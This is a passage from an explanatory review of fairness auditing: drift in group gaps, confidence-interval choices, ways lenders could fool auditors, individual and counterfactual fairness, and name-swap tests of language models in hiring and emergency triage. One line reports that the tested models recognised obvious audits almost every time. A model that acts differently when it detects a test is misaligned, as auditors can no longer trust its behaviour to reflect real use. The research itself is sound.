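Much of the evidence about detecting drift in these gaps comes from simulations. Narla artificially shifted the gaps of 21 models and monitored them with a chart. The chart flagged nine models almost immediately because their gaps had never been within the tolerance, and another five within eight steps of the shift. It never flagged the other seven, including one whose gap reached nearly 13 points. Because Narla set the size of each shift, these results measure the chart's performance, not how often models become unfair in use. Chugg and colleagues also simulated drift, by replacing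 a fair model with an unfair one partway through the data.

*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) reports drift in real patients, based on records of about 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals from 2013 to 2023. The researchers trained models on the 2013 data to predict death, pneumonia and unplanned return to hospital within 30 days, and checked them every quarter. They updated a second set of models whenever the scores became less reliable for patients overall.

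The original pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and white patients, but more so for Black patients. Updating it improved accuracy for both groups but didn't close the gap. The accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three original models. Updates returned this gap almost to its starting level for hospital returns, reversed part of the increase for deaths, and made no difference for pneumonia.

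A narrowing gap did not always mean that the model had improved. In the pneumonia model, the gap in calibration between men's and women's scores narrowed because calibration got worse for men. Updating the model corrected the men's scores more than the women's, which left a wider gap than in the old model. An operator who monitored only the gap would have preferred the old model, even though its scores were less reliable for men.

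This study used data from real patients, but the researchers built the models for the study, and no hospital used them to treat anyone. The study therefore can't show how a model's predictions change patients' care, and therefore the data collected later. Evidence from models in live use is more limited. Davis and colleagues cite a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% early in the coronavirus pandemic, which led to its temporary shutdown, but that was a change in overall performance, not a gap between groups. Amsterdam's pilot is a closer example, because the direction of the bias reversed when the city tried its model on new applications.

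### Checking whether an update narrowed a gap

An operator can test an update by running the old and new models on the same cases and comparing the gaps. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) shows that the conclusion can depend on how the analyst calculates the interval.

Two common methods compute a 95% confidence interval from the same bootstrap samples. The percentile method takes the middle 95% of the bootstrap results. The basic method reflects that interval around the original estimate. Suppose an update changed the gap by an estimated −2 points, and the percentile interval runs from −3 to 0.5. Its upper end is 2.5 points above the estimate and its lower end is one point below. Reflection swaps these distances, giving an interval from −4.5 to −1. The two intervals are equally wide, but only the basic interval excludes zero.

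Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits of the true positive rate, each covering ten periods with 1,250 people per period. An audit was conclusive if its interval showed that the gap had grown by more than half a point, had shrunk by more than half a point, or had changed by no more than that:

| | Percentile | Basic |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals containing the true change (target 95%) | 92.2% | 84.6% |
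| Correct conclusions | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong conclusions | 3 | 43 |
| Inconclusive | 1,919 | 1,581 |

The basic method gave nearly five times as many correct conclusions as the percentile method, but also 14 times as many wrong ones. Thirteen of the basic method's wrong conclusions were that the gap had shrunk when it hadn't. Among conclusive audits, 10.3% were wrong with the basic method, compared with 3.7% with the percentile method. An operator that wants to announce an improvement therefore has a motive to try both methods and report the more convenient result, unless it has to choose a method before seeing the data. These figures come from one simulated setting, and in some others the basic method's interval contained the true change more often than the percentile method's did.

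Chance is hard to rule out partly because analysts usually ignore the direction of a gap. If two groups have the same true rate, chance will put one ahead in some samples and the other ahead in others. These errors would cancel out in an average, but they all count as gaps once the analyst drops the plus and minus signs. In an example from Ceross and Zhu, the old model has no gap and the new one has a gap of 5 points. With 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, the old model appears to have a gap of about 2 points on average, so the update seems to have added only 3 points. Averaging over more periods makes the estimate steadier but doesn't bring it closer to 5.

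Keeping the sign of the gap also shows which group it harms. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) keeps it for that reason. Analysts should also report each group's own rates, because a gap can shrink while a group's error rate rises. In Ceross and Zhu's comparison of employment predictions from US census data, updating the models reduced the gap in false positive rates by 0.7 points when every record counted equally, but increased it by 0.5 points when records were weighted by the number of people they represented. The false positive rate for Black people rose in both cases.

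### Audits with limited access

Outside auditors often have to query a model one case at a time, and each query may cost money. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tested how many queries such an audit needs. The models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and the auditor had to decide whether the gap between men and women exceeded 5 points. The auditor could stop as soon as the evidence was strong enough in either direction, or after 4,000 queries.

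The auditor needed an average of 191 queries to detect a 17-point gap in one model's selection rates, and 2,349 to detect a 9-point gap in another's. Access to logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities, reduced these averages to 77 and 708. But an audit of logits compares average scores rather than decisions, so it can't show whether a model complies with a rule about decisions.

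Equal opportunity was harder to check because the auditor could use only people who actually earned more than $50,000. For one model with a true gap of 7.5 points, 16 of 20 audits were inconclusive. Checking all 3,362 available cases gave the right answer every time, but this was almost guaranteed because the researchers had used the same cases to define the right answer. A regulator that sets a tolerance of 5 points should expect many inconclusive audits of models with gaps of 7 or 8 points, and needs a rule for handling them.

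### How to pass an audit and still discriminate

These methods assume that the operator answers honestly. Suppose an auditor sends the lender 500 invented applicants from each group in one batch. If the lender recognises the batch, it can approve half of each group while still approving 60% of real applicants in group A and 40% in group B. An audit based on the log avoids this trick, but the lender controls the log. It could report an approval rate of 60% for both groups by leaving out 333 of the 600 people it refused in group B.

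Auditors can look for answers that make no sense. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proposes that the auditor first work out what a plausible model for the task would do. A lender that suddenly refused applicants with excellent records to equalise approval rates between groups would then stand out, but it would be harder to notice if it changed only borderline decisions.

An auditor can also hide which cases it is testing. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) does this with private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that lets someone look up entries in a list without revealing which ones. Suppose a lender could pass by changing 100 of its answers to 1,000 test cases. If the auditor hides those cases in a list of 10,000, the lender has to change about 1,000 answers to get the same effect, which makes the auditor more likely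 to catch it by checking some answers separately. The lender still knows the full list, so it could change its answers to the whole list and treat real applicants differently.

Ajarra and Basu consider an operator that starts to falsify answers when the auditor's estimate of the gap begins to look bad. Their method can recover the true gap only if the operator falsifies fewer than half of its answers on average. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that earlier defences all rely on the auditor being honest, and considers an operator that works through a dishonest auditor.

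An operator can also pass an audit without lying. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) studies changes that a model's owner can make without affecting the measure under audit. If a regulator monitors only the lender's approval rates, the lender could update its model to refuse 80 people in group B who would repay and approve 80 who would default in their place. The approval rate for group B would stay at 40%, but the true positive rate would fall from 80% to 60%. Hiding the test cases wouldn't help, because every answer would be genuine. The lender's own records would eventually show that the share of its group B borrowers who were repaying had also fallen from 80% to 60%.

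A more profitable method for the lender would be to approve the same people in group B but charge them higher interest than equally risky people in group A. If they still repaid, a log of yes-or-no decisions and repayments would look the same as before.

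## Treating similar people alike

Group measures compare averages, so a lender can satisfy them and still treat particular people badly. The careless lender that chose group B's borrowers by lottery approved both groups at equal rates, but it turned away reliable applicants and lent to people who were unlikely to repay. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a more deliberate version, in which an organisation selects unqualified members of a minority and later uses their failure to justify rejecting others. The paper instead proposes that any two people who are similar for the task should receive similar treatment, a rule known as individual fairness.

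### The Lipschitz condition

The rule needs a number for how much two people differ in ways that matter for the task, from 0 (no relevant difference) to 1 (completely different). The difference in their treatment may not exceed this distance:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and d(x, y) is the distance between them. M is the decision rule, which gives each person a probability of each outcome, and D measures how far apart two people's probabilities are. If the only outcomes are approval and refusal, D is the difference between the two people's chances of approval. Mathematicians call this kind of limit a Lipschitz condition.

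Suppose the lender gives Ana an 80% chance of approval, Ben 65% and Cara 50%:

| Pair | Distance | Difference in approval chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.05 | 0.15 | Violates |
| Ben and Cara | 0.30 | 0.15 | Satisfies |
| Ana and Cara | 0.32 | 0.30 | Satisfies |

Ben's chance is 15 points from both Ana's and Cara's, but only the gap with Ana violates the condition, because he and Ana are almost alike. The lender could satisfy the condition equally well by raising Ben's chance to 75% or lowering Ana's to 70%.

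With more than two outcomes, D is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability across outcomes. This detects the lender that approves equally risky people at the same rate but charges group B more. If one applicant has an 80% chance of a cheap loan and the other has an 80% chance of an expensive one, D is (0.8 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.8, even though the distance between the applicants is zero.

Giving everyone the same chance always satisfies the condition, but it makes the model useless. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the lender choose the permitted rule that costs it least, which can be found by linear programming. In the loan example, suppose the distance between two applicants is the gap between their scores, and a default costs 1.5 times what a repaid loan earns. The lender's current rule earns 800 − 1.5 × 200 = 500 units. The most profitable permitted rule earns only 324 units,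 approving 80% of applicants who score 0.9 and 60%, 40%, 20% and 0% of those at each successively lower score.

This cost depends heavily on the scale of the distance. If the distance between any two scores were doubled, the lender could approve everyone who scores 0.9, 80% of those at 0.7 and 40% of those at 0.5, and earn 463.

### Why the decisions are random

A yes-or-no threshold violates the condition for people with scores just above and below it. With a threshold of 0.6, an applicant who scores 0.601 gets a loan and one who scores 0.599 does not. The distance between them is 0.002, but the difference in treatment is 1, the largest possible. Moving the threshold only changes which applicants this affects. Dwork and colleagues use random decisions because the probability of getting a loan can fall gradually as scores fall.

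Randomness has drawbacks. Under the 324-unit rule, the lender randomly refuses one in five of its best applicants. Someone with a 20% chance of approval who applied ten times would have an 89% chance of getting at least one loan. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, also point out that treating the same person differently on different occasions seems unfair in itself. They study how to turn such probabilities into fixed decisions.

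The lender could give each applicant a separate random threshold and approve anyone whose chance of approval is above theirs. The total number of loans would be fairly predictable, but two applicants with chances of 80% and 75% would get different decisions 35% of the time. If the lender drew one random threshold for everybody, that would fall to 5%. But under the 324-unit rule, the lender would have a 20% chance of approving nobody and a 20% chance of approving 1,380 people. Wu and colleagues propose a compromise in which applicants are more likely to share a threshold the more similar they are.

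### Where the distance comes from

The condition can be no better than the distance used to measure how similar two people are. Dwork and colleagues call finding such a distance one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) object in *Learning Fair Representations* that this approach partly replaces the problem of making fair decisions with the problem of defining a fair distance.

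The easiest way to measure how similar two people are is to calculate the distance between their recorded features. In a hiring example, *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) divides the difference between two candidates' job experience by the largest difference in the data. If a lender did this with income and the largest difference was $100,000, two applicants whose incomes differed by $10,000 would be 0.1 apart. If a new applicant earned $1 million more than the poorest one, the same two applicants would be only 0.01 apart, and the lender would have to treat them almost identically. Someone also has to decide how much income should count compared with other features, such as past missed payments.

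Experts would struggle to rate similarity directly, because 2,000 applicants form almost two million pairs and few people could say whether two applicants are 0.15 or 0.20 apart. It is easier to say whether one applicant is more like a second or a third. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) learn a distance from answers to such questions. They note that an earlier method by Christina Ilvento also needed some numerical judgements and required the comparisons to be answered without error.

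A Bradley–Terry model allows for mistakes by assuming that experts err more often when the choice is close. The chance that an expert says applicant i is more like j than k is:

1 / (1 + exp[d(i, j)² − d(i, k)²])

If j is at distance 1 and k is at distance 2, the expert picks j 95% of the time, but only 55% of the time if k is at distance 1.1. The algorithm first roughly estimates how much each feature and combination of features should count, then adjusts these weights in small steps to make the observed answers as likely as possible.

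Olson and colleagues tested this on invented data and on real records about employment, credit card default and diabetes. They trained models to be fair according to the learned distance. Recalculating a measure of individual fairness with the true distance changed it by less than 1%. But they generated the "true" distances at random and simulated the experts' answers, so the tests don't show whether real experts agree on a distance. The tests on invented data used about 840,000 answers for 120 people. At ten seconds each, that would take over 2,300 hours, though the method might work with far fewer answers.

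The learned distance also does not determine how large a gap in treatment is acceptable. Its scale reflects how consistently experts answer, so someone still has to decide how many percentage points of difference in approval a distance of 1 should allow. That decision can have a large effect, as the lender's profits of 324 and 463 show.

Any of these methods can build past discrimination into the distance. Suppose two applicants do the same work equally well, but employers pay the one from group A $40,000 and the one from group B $32,000. If the lender divides income differences by $50,000, the applicants are 0.16 apart, so it can approve the first with a probability of 80% and the second with 64% without violating the condition. If it corrected for the pay gap, the distance would be zero and the same probabilities would violate the condition. Dwork and colleagues discuss adjustments like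 this, such as treating the strongest members of a disadvantaged group as similar to the strongest members of another group. The lender would need to know people's groups and how much of the pay gap discrimination caused.

A lender that chooses its own distance measure can give address so much weight that people in different neighbourhoods never count as similar. It could then refuse everyone in a district and still meet the requirement to treat similar people alike. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2023) argues more generally that this requirement is very weak for some choices of features and distance.

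### Checking a prediction log

Once an auditor has a distance, meaning a measure of how different two people are, a log of inputs and decisions is enough to check whether the model treats similar people alike. The auditor doesn't need to know who repaid a loan, and needs group membership only if the distance uses it. The distance can also use information that the model lacks. For example, an auditor of the health algorithm that predicted cost could have treated equally ill patients as similar, then looked for pairs with very different scores.

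The consistency score, which Zemel and colleagues introduced, compares each person's decision with those of the most similar people in the log:

consistency = 1 − (1/n) Σ | ŷᵢ − average ŷ of i's k nearest neighbours |

Here n is the number of people, and ŷ is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The open-source toolkit AIF360 uses five neighbours by default. If the lender approves someone and three of their five neighbours, the difference is |1 − 0.6| = 0.4. The score is one minus the average of these differences, so a score of 1 means everyone got the same decision as their neighbours.

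Analysts should check which formula their software uses. The 2013 paper printed a version that adds up the neighbours' decisions instead of averaging them, and an older page of AIF360's documentation repeated it. With five neighbours, a lender that approves everybody scores 0.2 under that version instead of 1.

Because the score is an average, it can hide serious cases. If the lender refused ten people whose neighbours it had all approved, and treated everyone else consistently, the score would still be about 0.99. The score also compares people only with their nearest neighbours. If the lender refused everyone in a poor district, and their nearest neighbours in the data all lived there too, each refusal would look consistent.

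Searching for individual violations avoids averaging across cases. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, built a monitor that compares each new case with all earlier ones. If similar people got a different decision, it raises an alert and lists their cases for someone to review.

The simplest search compares the new applicant with every past applicant on every feature, so it slows down as the log grows. With a million past applicants and 20 features, each new application takes 20 million comparisons. The researchers also tried sorting past cases so that the monitor could skip most of them, and dividing the features among several processors. The simple search was fastest on short logs, but some of the other methods did better on a dataset of 10.5 million entries. With any of these methods, the operator has to keep every past applicant's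 details, whereas a monitor of group approval rates needs only a few running totals. If the distance measure used ethnicity, the operator would have to keep that too, which EU law makes difficult.

An auditor can rank violations by dividing the difference in treatment by the distance. For Ana and Ben, this gives 0.15 / 0.05 = 3. For the applicants who scored 0.601 and 0.599, it gives 500. In a log of yes-or-no decisions, the worst pair may therefore only be the two people closest together on either side of the threshold. Comparing scores instead of decisions avoids this. Olson and colleagues still found the worst-pair figure too variable to rely on. They mainly used the average drop in a model's performance on slightly altered versions of the same people.

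Unlike a group statistic, a violating pair gives a rejected applicant a specific case to point to. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that any failure of individual fairness should produce finite evidence of this kind. A search that finds no violating pair proves much less because, as Gupta and colleagues note, a model may be unfair to pairs of people who have not yet applied.

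### When retraining changes the decision

A model can treat similar people alike and still be arbitrary, because an equally accurate model might have given all of them the opposite decision. Training often involves random choices, such as which past cases to set aside for testing, so two training runs can produce models that are equally accurate but make different predictions for the same person. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

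The lender's model is wrong about 400 of the 2,000 applicants. Suppose the lender retrains it, and the new model is also wrong about 400, of whom 300 are the same people. Each model is then wrong about 100 applicants whom the other gets right. The models therefore disagree about 200 applicants, so the decisions for one applicant in ten depend on which model the lender happens to keep.

A lender can find applicants whose decisions are arbitrary by training 100 models on random samples of the same past cases, keeping those that are about equally accurate, and running them all on the same applicants. If it keeps all 100 and 90 of them approve someone, two models picked at random will agree about that person 82% of the time. If 50 approve, they will agree only about half the time, so the decision is close to random. The lender should also compare groups, because if it has fewer past cases from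 group B, more of that group's decisions may be arbitrary, even if approval rates and error rates match.

This test requires the training data and many training runs, so an outside auditor usually can't do it. Running an old and a new version of the model on the same log is easier, but the developer may have changed the data or the design between versions, so some reversals may not be due to chance. The lender can reduce the problem by averaging the scores of many models, or by asking staff to review applicants on whom the models disagree.

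Models that agree on a decision can all be wrong. For example, if a hospital trained 100 models to predict medical spending as a measure of illness, they might all underestimate how ill Black patients are.

### Fleisher's objections

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that treating similar people alike cannot define fairness, and that auditors should not rely on it alone. A college that rejected every applicant would treat similar people alike, and so would a court that raised everyone's risk score by the same amount for no reason. Fleisher finds it unconvincing to reply that these decisions are wrong but not unfair, since a rejected applicant who called the decision unfair would seem to be right. The objection holds, but it also applies to group measures, because a lender that refuses everybody satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds.

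Fleisher also doubts that human judges can supply a fair distance. Asking more judges evens out random mistakes but not a prejudice that most of them share. A better learning algorithm doesn't help, because it only reproduces the distance behind the judges' answers more accurately, including any prejudice in it. Fleisher recommends also using group measures, since they may reveal a bias that shows up only across many cases. This solves only part of the problem, because a gap between groups can show that something needs explaining but not that the judges caused it.

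A deeper problem is that choosing the distance requires moral judgements. Fleisher imagines a university whose model learns to prefer white applicants by copying the admissions committee's past decisions. The preference predicts success accurately, because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. Another university adds points to Black applicants' test scores because they have had less access to test preparation, so it treats a Black applicant with 1250 points as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Each university can satisfy the condition with a distance that fits its policy, so distinguishing the policies requires a prior judgement about fairness. Supporters can reply that a distance still combines many such judgements and helps find decisions that conflict with them. Fleisher considers this reply promising, but it gives up the claim that the condition defines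 fairness. It is still a good reply for auditors, who need a usable test more than a definition.

Sometimes there may be no correct distance. In Fleisher's example, an admissions committee can't choose between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Their grades and test scores are the same. Claire then retakes the test and gains 20 points, but the committee still can't choose. If being unable to choose means that two applicants are equally far from the ideal student, Bridget must be as far away as Claire was both before and after the retake. But Claire's higher score clearly moved her closer, so no set of distances fits. Fleisher suggests replacing distances with a rough ranking, but concedes that this would lose information about how large the differences are.

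Nobody has fully answered this objection, but it matters less for an audit than for a definition. The condition only limits how differently the committee may treat two people, so an auditor can often use a rough upper bound on the distance between them. If the committee agrees that Bridget and Claire are no more than 0.1 apart, giving one a 90% chance of admission and the other 50% violates the condition, whatever the exact distance.

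## Changing only the group marker

A paired test compares each applicant with a copy that differs only in a marker of group membership, such as a first name or the word "female". This avoids having to judge how similar two different applicants are. If the model always gives the same output for the same case, any difference between its outputs for the pair is caused by the marker.

### From job applications to queries

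Social scientists developed the method to study employers. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious CVs that had distinctively white or Black names. CVs with white names received about 50% more callbacks, a gap of 3.2 percentage points, according to Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. In a larger experiment by Kline and colleagues, Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, according to Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) in *Before a Human Reads the Name*.

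An auditor can give a model two versions of one application that differ only in the name, and see whether the prediction changes for that applicant. If the model keeps no memory of earlier queries, the first version can't affect its response to the second. An employer would probably notice the same CV under two names, so researchers testing employers usually send comparable CVs instead and can only compare averages. The auditor needs black-box access to the model, but no outcome data or record of anyone's real group.

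### Counting flips in both directions

Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 applications to the lender's model, each marked once as group A and once as group B:

| | B version approved | B version refused |
|---|---|---|
| A version approved | 470 | 30 |
| A version refused | 10 | 490 |

The model approves 500 A versions and 480 B versions, a gap of 2 percentage points. But changing the marker changed the result for 40 people, of whom 30 were approved only as members of group A and 10 only as members of group B. If 20 results had changed in each direction, the gap would have been zero even though 40 people's results still depended on the marker.

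Statisticians call these 40 pairs discordant. McNemar's test checks whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of flips against group B and c is the number in its favour. The result is 19² / 40 = 9.0, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The two-proportion z-test gives only 0.89 for the same approval rates, which is not significant. It treats the two versions as different people, so it allows for differences between applicants that pairing has removed. With 20 flips each way, McNemar's statistic is 0.03 even though the marker changed 40 decisions, because the test can only show whether flips favour one group.

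To find that out, the auditor should also submit some identical copies of applications and measure how often the model's answer changes. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, usually pick their words partly at random, and they sometimes answer the same text differently even with this randomness turned off. If the lender's model changed its answer for 4% of repeated applications, chance alone could explain 20 flips each way.

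Swapping two names from the same group is another useful control, because a model may react to a name for reasons unrelated to the group. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) measured how subjective the wording was in CV summaries written by language models. With GPT-4o mini, swapping names between groups caused extreme changes only 3% to 6% more often than swapping names within a group. With Gemma, for one pair of groups, between-group swaps caused extreme changes almost twice as often as within-group swaps.

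### Grading what a chatbot writes

A chatbot's replies to the same request almost always differ in wording, so someone has to grade the differences before counting them. OpenAI graded such differences on a large scale in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024). ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later chats. The researchers took the opening messages of real chats and generated new replies as if the user had a typically female or male name, or a name associated with a particular race. They used only opening messages because later messages depend on the earlier replies.

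Another model, GPT-4o, compared the replies in pairs. It judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype, and if so, which reply would have to go to the woman. The researchers didn't tell it which reply had gone to which name, because when they did, it labelled almost any difference as harmful. It graded each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, in case it favoured the reply it read first.

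The final measure was the rate of stereotyped pairs minus the rate of reversed ones. Suppose a chatbot suggests teaching projects half the time and engineering projects the other half, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get teaching and the man engineering, and in another quarter they will get the reverse, so the net rate is zero.

For every model except the oldest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% on random chats and below 1% on each of 66 common tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate exceeded 2% when users asked for a story. The researchers found no significant differences in the quality of replies, including their accuracy.

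The results for gender are more reliable than those for race. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.86 for gender, 0.67 for comparisons of Black and white names, and 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and white names. Two of Meta's Llama models matched people's ratings much better on the Hispanic and white comparison, at 0.59 and 0.69, so a different grader might have changed the results for that comparison.

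### CV screening by language models

Screening decisions are easier to compare because the model can answer yes or no. Gao and colleagues matched invented candidates to 6,006 real job postings and asked 14 models whether to call each one back. Each model judged 24,024 pairs that differed only in a distinctively Black or white name. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | Only the white name got a callback | Only the Black name got a callback | Pairs that flipped | Average gap |
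|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | 2.1 points for white names |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | 3.0 points for Black names |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | 0.7 points for Black names |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | 0.1 points, not significant |

GPT-3.5 Turbo significantly favoured white names, while the 13 newer models either favoured Black names or showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, while most of the newer models tested for gender favoured women. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, but GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only model in the older generation.

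The average gap between groups has shrunk in OpenAI's models, but the name changed more decisions in GPT-5.4 mini than in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gemma had a significant average gap, yet the name changed its decisions less than a third as often as it changed GPT-5.4 mini's. Some of these changes may be noise, because the researchers assumed that turning randomness off made every answer repeatable.

### Why the studies disagree

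More realistic tests can produce larger gaps. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models screening job candidates a company name, a description of its culture and instructions such as accepting only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Instructions to avoid bias, which had worked in simpler tests, no longer worked.

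Keita and colleagues found an advantage for men in salary estimates. They made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs and had five models estimate a salary for each, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%. One of the models was GPT-4o mini, which favoured women for callbacks in the study by Gao and colleagues.

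The two studies changed different things. Keita and colleagues changed the name, title and pronouns, but also added descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a follow-up with 300 CVs, they varied the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. For GPT-4o mini, the descriptions raised men's estimated salaries, but the name, title and pronouns had no significant effect. The conflict between the studies may therefore come from the added descriptions. For DeepSeek in the recruiter role, the name, title and pronouns alone raised the estimate by about 1.5%. Some of the descriptions, such as "technical lead", could pass for qualifications, which makes them poor markers of gender.

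Different markers for the same group may not be interchangeable. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of 14.8 million prompts in which such markers had only partly overlapping effects on the replies. A model may also fail to recognise the group from the marker. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group in each CV, they were right at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 48% of the time for Native American ones. A small gap for Native American applicants could therefore mean that the models often didn't recognise the group.

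The measured bias also depends on the form of the question. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only in the name. When the models rated applicants one at a time, minority applicants had an advantage about half as large as an earlier benchmark had reported. When the models ranked applicants side by side, being listed first helped as much as any demographic effect. An auditor who puts both versions in one query therefore has to repeat it with the order reversed.

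The models also recognised obvious audits almost every time, so their answers may not show how they treat real applicants. A test would be harder to recognise if its cases came from the prediction log and were sent one at a time in the operator's usual format.

The permitted answers can also hide a bias. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) describes an audit that found no demographic effect in a decision model, partly because the model could answer "don't know". Another study found that removing this option replaced "don't know" answers with confident stereotypes.

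### Emergency triage

Emergency departments in the US commonly rate patients from 1 (most urgent) to 5 on the Emergency Severity Index. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) took 9,346 cases from a Boston hospital's records and changed only the patient's gender and an invented first name. Five models gave different ratings to the two versions of a case in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model.

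The study's own controls cast doubt on some of these figures. When the researchers removed the name, age and gender from both versions, the two became identical. Gemini 3 Flash's flip rate fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, which suggests that the markers had caused nearly all its flips. But DeepSeek-V3.1's rate barely changed, from 12.0% to 11.9%, and Nemotron 3 Super's rose from 43.8% to 63.5%. Most flips in these two models were probably due to instability rather than gender.

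Instability should not favour either gender, so the direction of the flips is better evidence of bias. With the markers present, DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the man, compared with a ratio of 1.00 without them. The imbalance was greatest for chest pain, where the woman received the less urgent rating in 91 flips and the man in 10. A calibration check would not have detected this, because women and men with the same rating from DeepSeek were admitted to hospital almost equally often.

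Changing the stated race has produced a gap in the opposite direction from the one found in the early CV experiments. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) took 120 real emergency cases and inserted the patient's race, so that "a 47-year-old male" became "a 47-year-old Black male" or "a 47-year-old White male". Teams of five copies of one model rated each case independently, then exchanged answers over two rounds, and a final step combined their answers into one decision. The researchers tried five models and four arrangements, in which each copy received every copy's answers, those of two neighbours, only the previous copy's, or only those passing through a central copy.

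They ran each of the 20 combinations three times. In 57 of the 60 runs, the team on average rated the Black version more urgent, and in the other three the gap was exactly zero. The study's counts add up to 438 decisions in which the Black version was rated more urgent and 121 in which the white version was, out of about 7,200. The average gap was below 0.07 of a triage level in every combination. The results were strikingly consistent, but all 60 runs used the same 120 cases, so a few unusual cases could have influenced every run.

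Discussion among the copies did not reliably shrink the gap. Every model had at least one arrangement in which the team's gap was at least as large as the gap in its members' independent answers, but the arrangement differed between models. An auditor who tests a model alone therefore can't tell how a team built from it will behave. Telling the final step to ignore race or hiding race from it made little difference, because the earlier ratings already reflected race. When the researchers told every copy to set stereotypes aside, the gap grew in 17 of the 20 combinations.

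Wang and colleagues propose giving each copy of the model a version of the patient with a different race. When every copy received all the others' answers, this reduced the gap between copies given the Black version and those given the white version by 67% to 94%. Omitting race for every copy was simpler and removed the gap entirely with about the same accuracy, though it would not help if other details in the record revealed race.

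More urgent care can delay treatment for someone else and lead to unnecessary tests, so it is not always an advantage. Markers other than race also matter. In an earlier study, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) reports that the study found medically unsupported differences by race, housing, income, and sexual orientation or gender identity.

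### Counterfactual fairness

Researchers often describe paired tests as checks of counterfactual fairness, but the two can give opposite answers. Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed the idea in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). It requires a person to get the same decision as they would have got if they had belonged to another group, including every change that membership would have caused in their life. For someone in group B with record x, the condition is:

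P(Ŷ if A = 1 | x, B) = P(Ŷ if B = 1 | x, B)

"Ŷ if A" is the decision the person would have received as a member of group A. Calculating it requires a causal model, a set of equations for how group membership affects schooling, income and so on. The analyst first uses the person's record to estimate what group membership did not cause, such as how hard they work. The analyst then changes the group, recalculates everything that depends on it, and runs the decision model on the new record.

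Suppose again that employers pay $40,000 to people in group A and $32,000 to people in group B for the same work, and that the lender approves anyone who earns at least $35,000. The lender refuses a woman in group B because she earns $32,000. In a paired test, the auditor changes her group but not her income. The lender refuses her again, so it passes the test. If she had been in group A, she would have earned $40,000 and the lender would have approved her, so it fails counterfactual fairness.

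The lender could pass by raising group B's recorded incomes by a quarter before applying the threshold. It would then fail the paired test, because changing this woman's marker to A would turn her approval into a refusal.

Counterfactual fairness captures harm that a paired test misses, but it depends on assumptions that analysts can't confirm from the prediction log. Two analysts who disagree about how much of the pay gap discrimination caused will reach different verdicts on the same decision. Young and Matthews cite Kusner's definition as the basis for their test, but they changed only the name and gender and kept the clinical details the same, so they ran a paired test.

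### Can race be switched?

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects to the assumption behind both methods that an analyst can change a person's race while the rest of the person stays the same. She argues that race is a social category, made up of the meanings and relationships that a society attaches to it. On this view, there is no underlying person who could be first Black and then white. Two identical CVs may also describe different achievements, because one applicant may have overcome more obstacles than the other to earn the same degree from an elite university.

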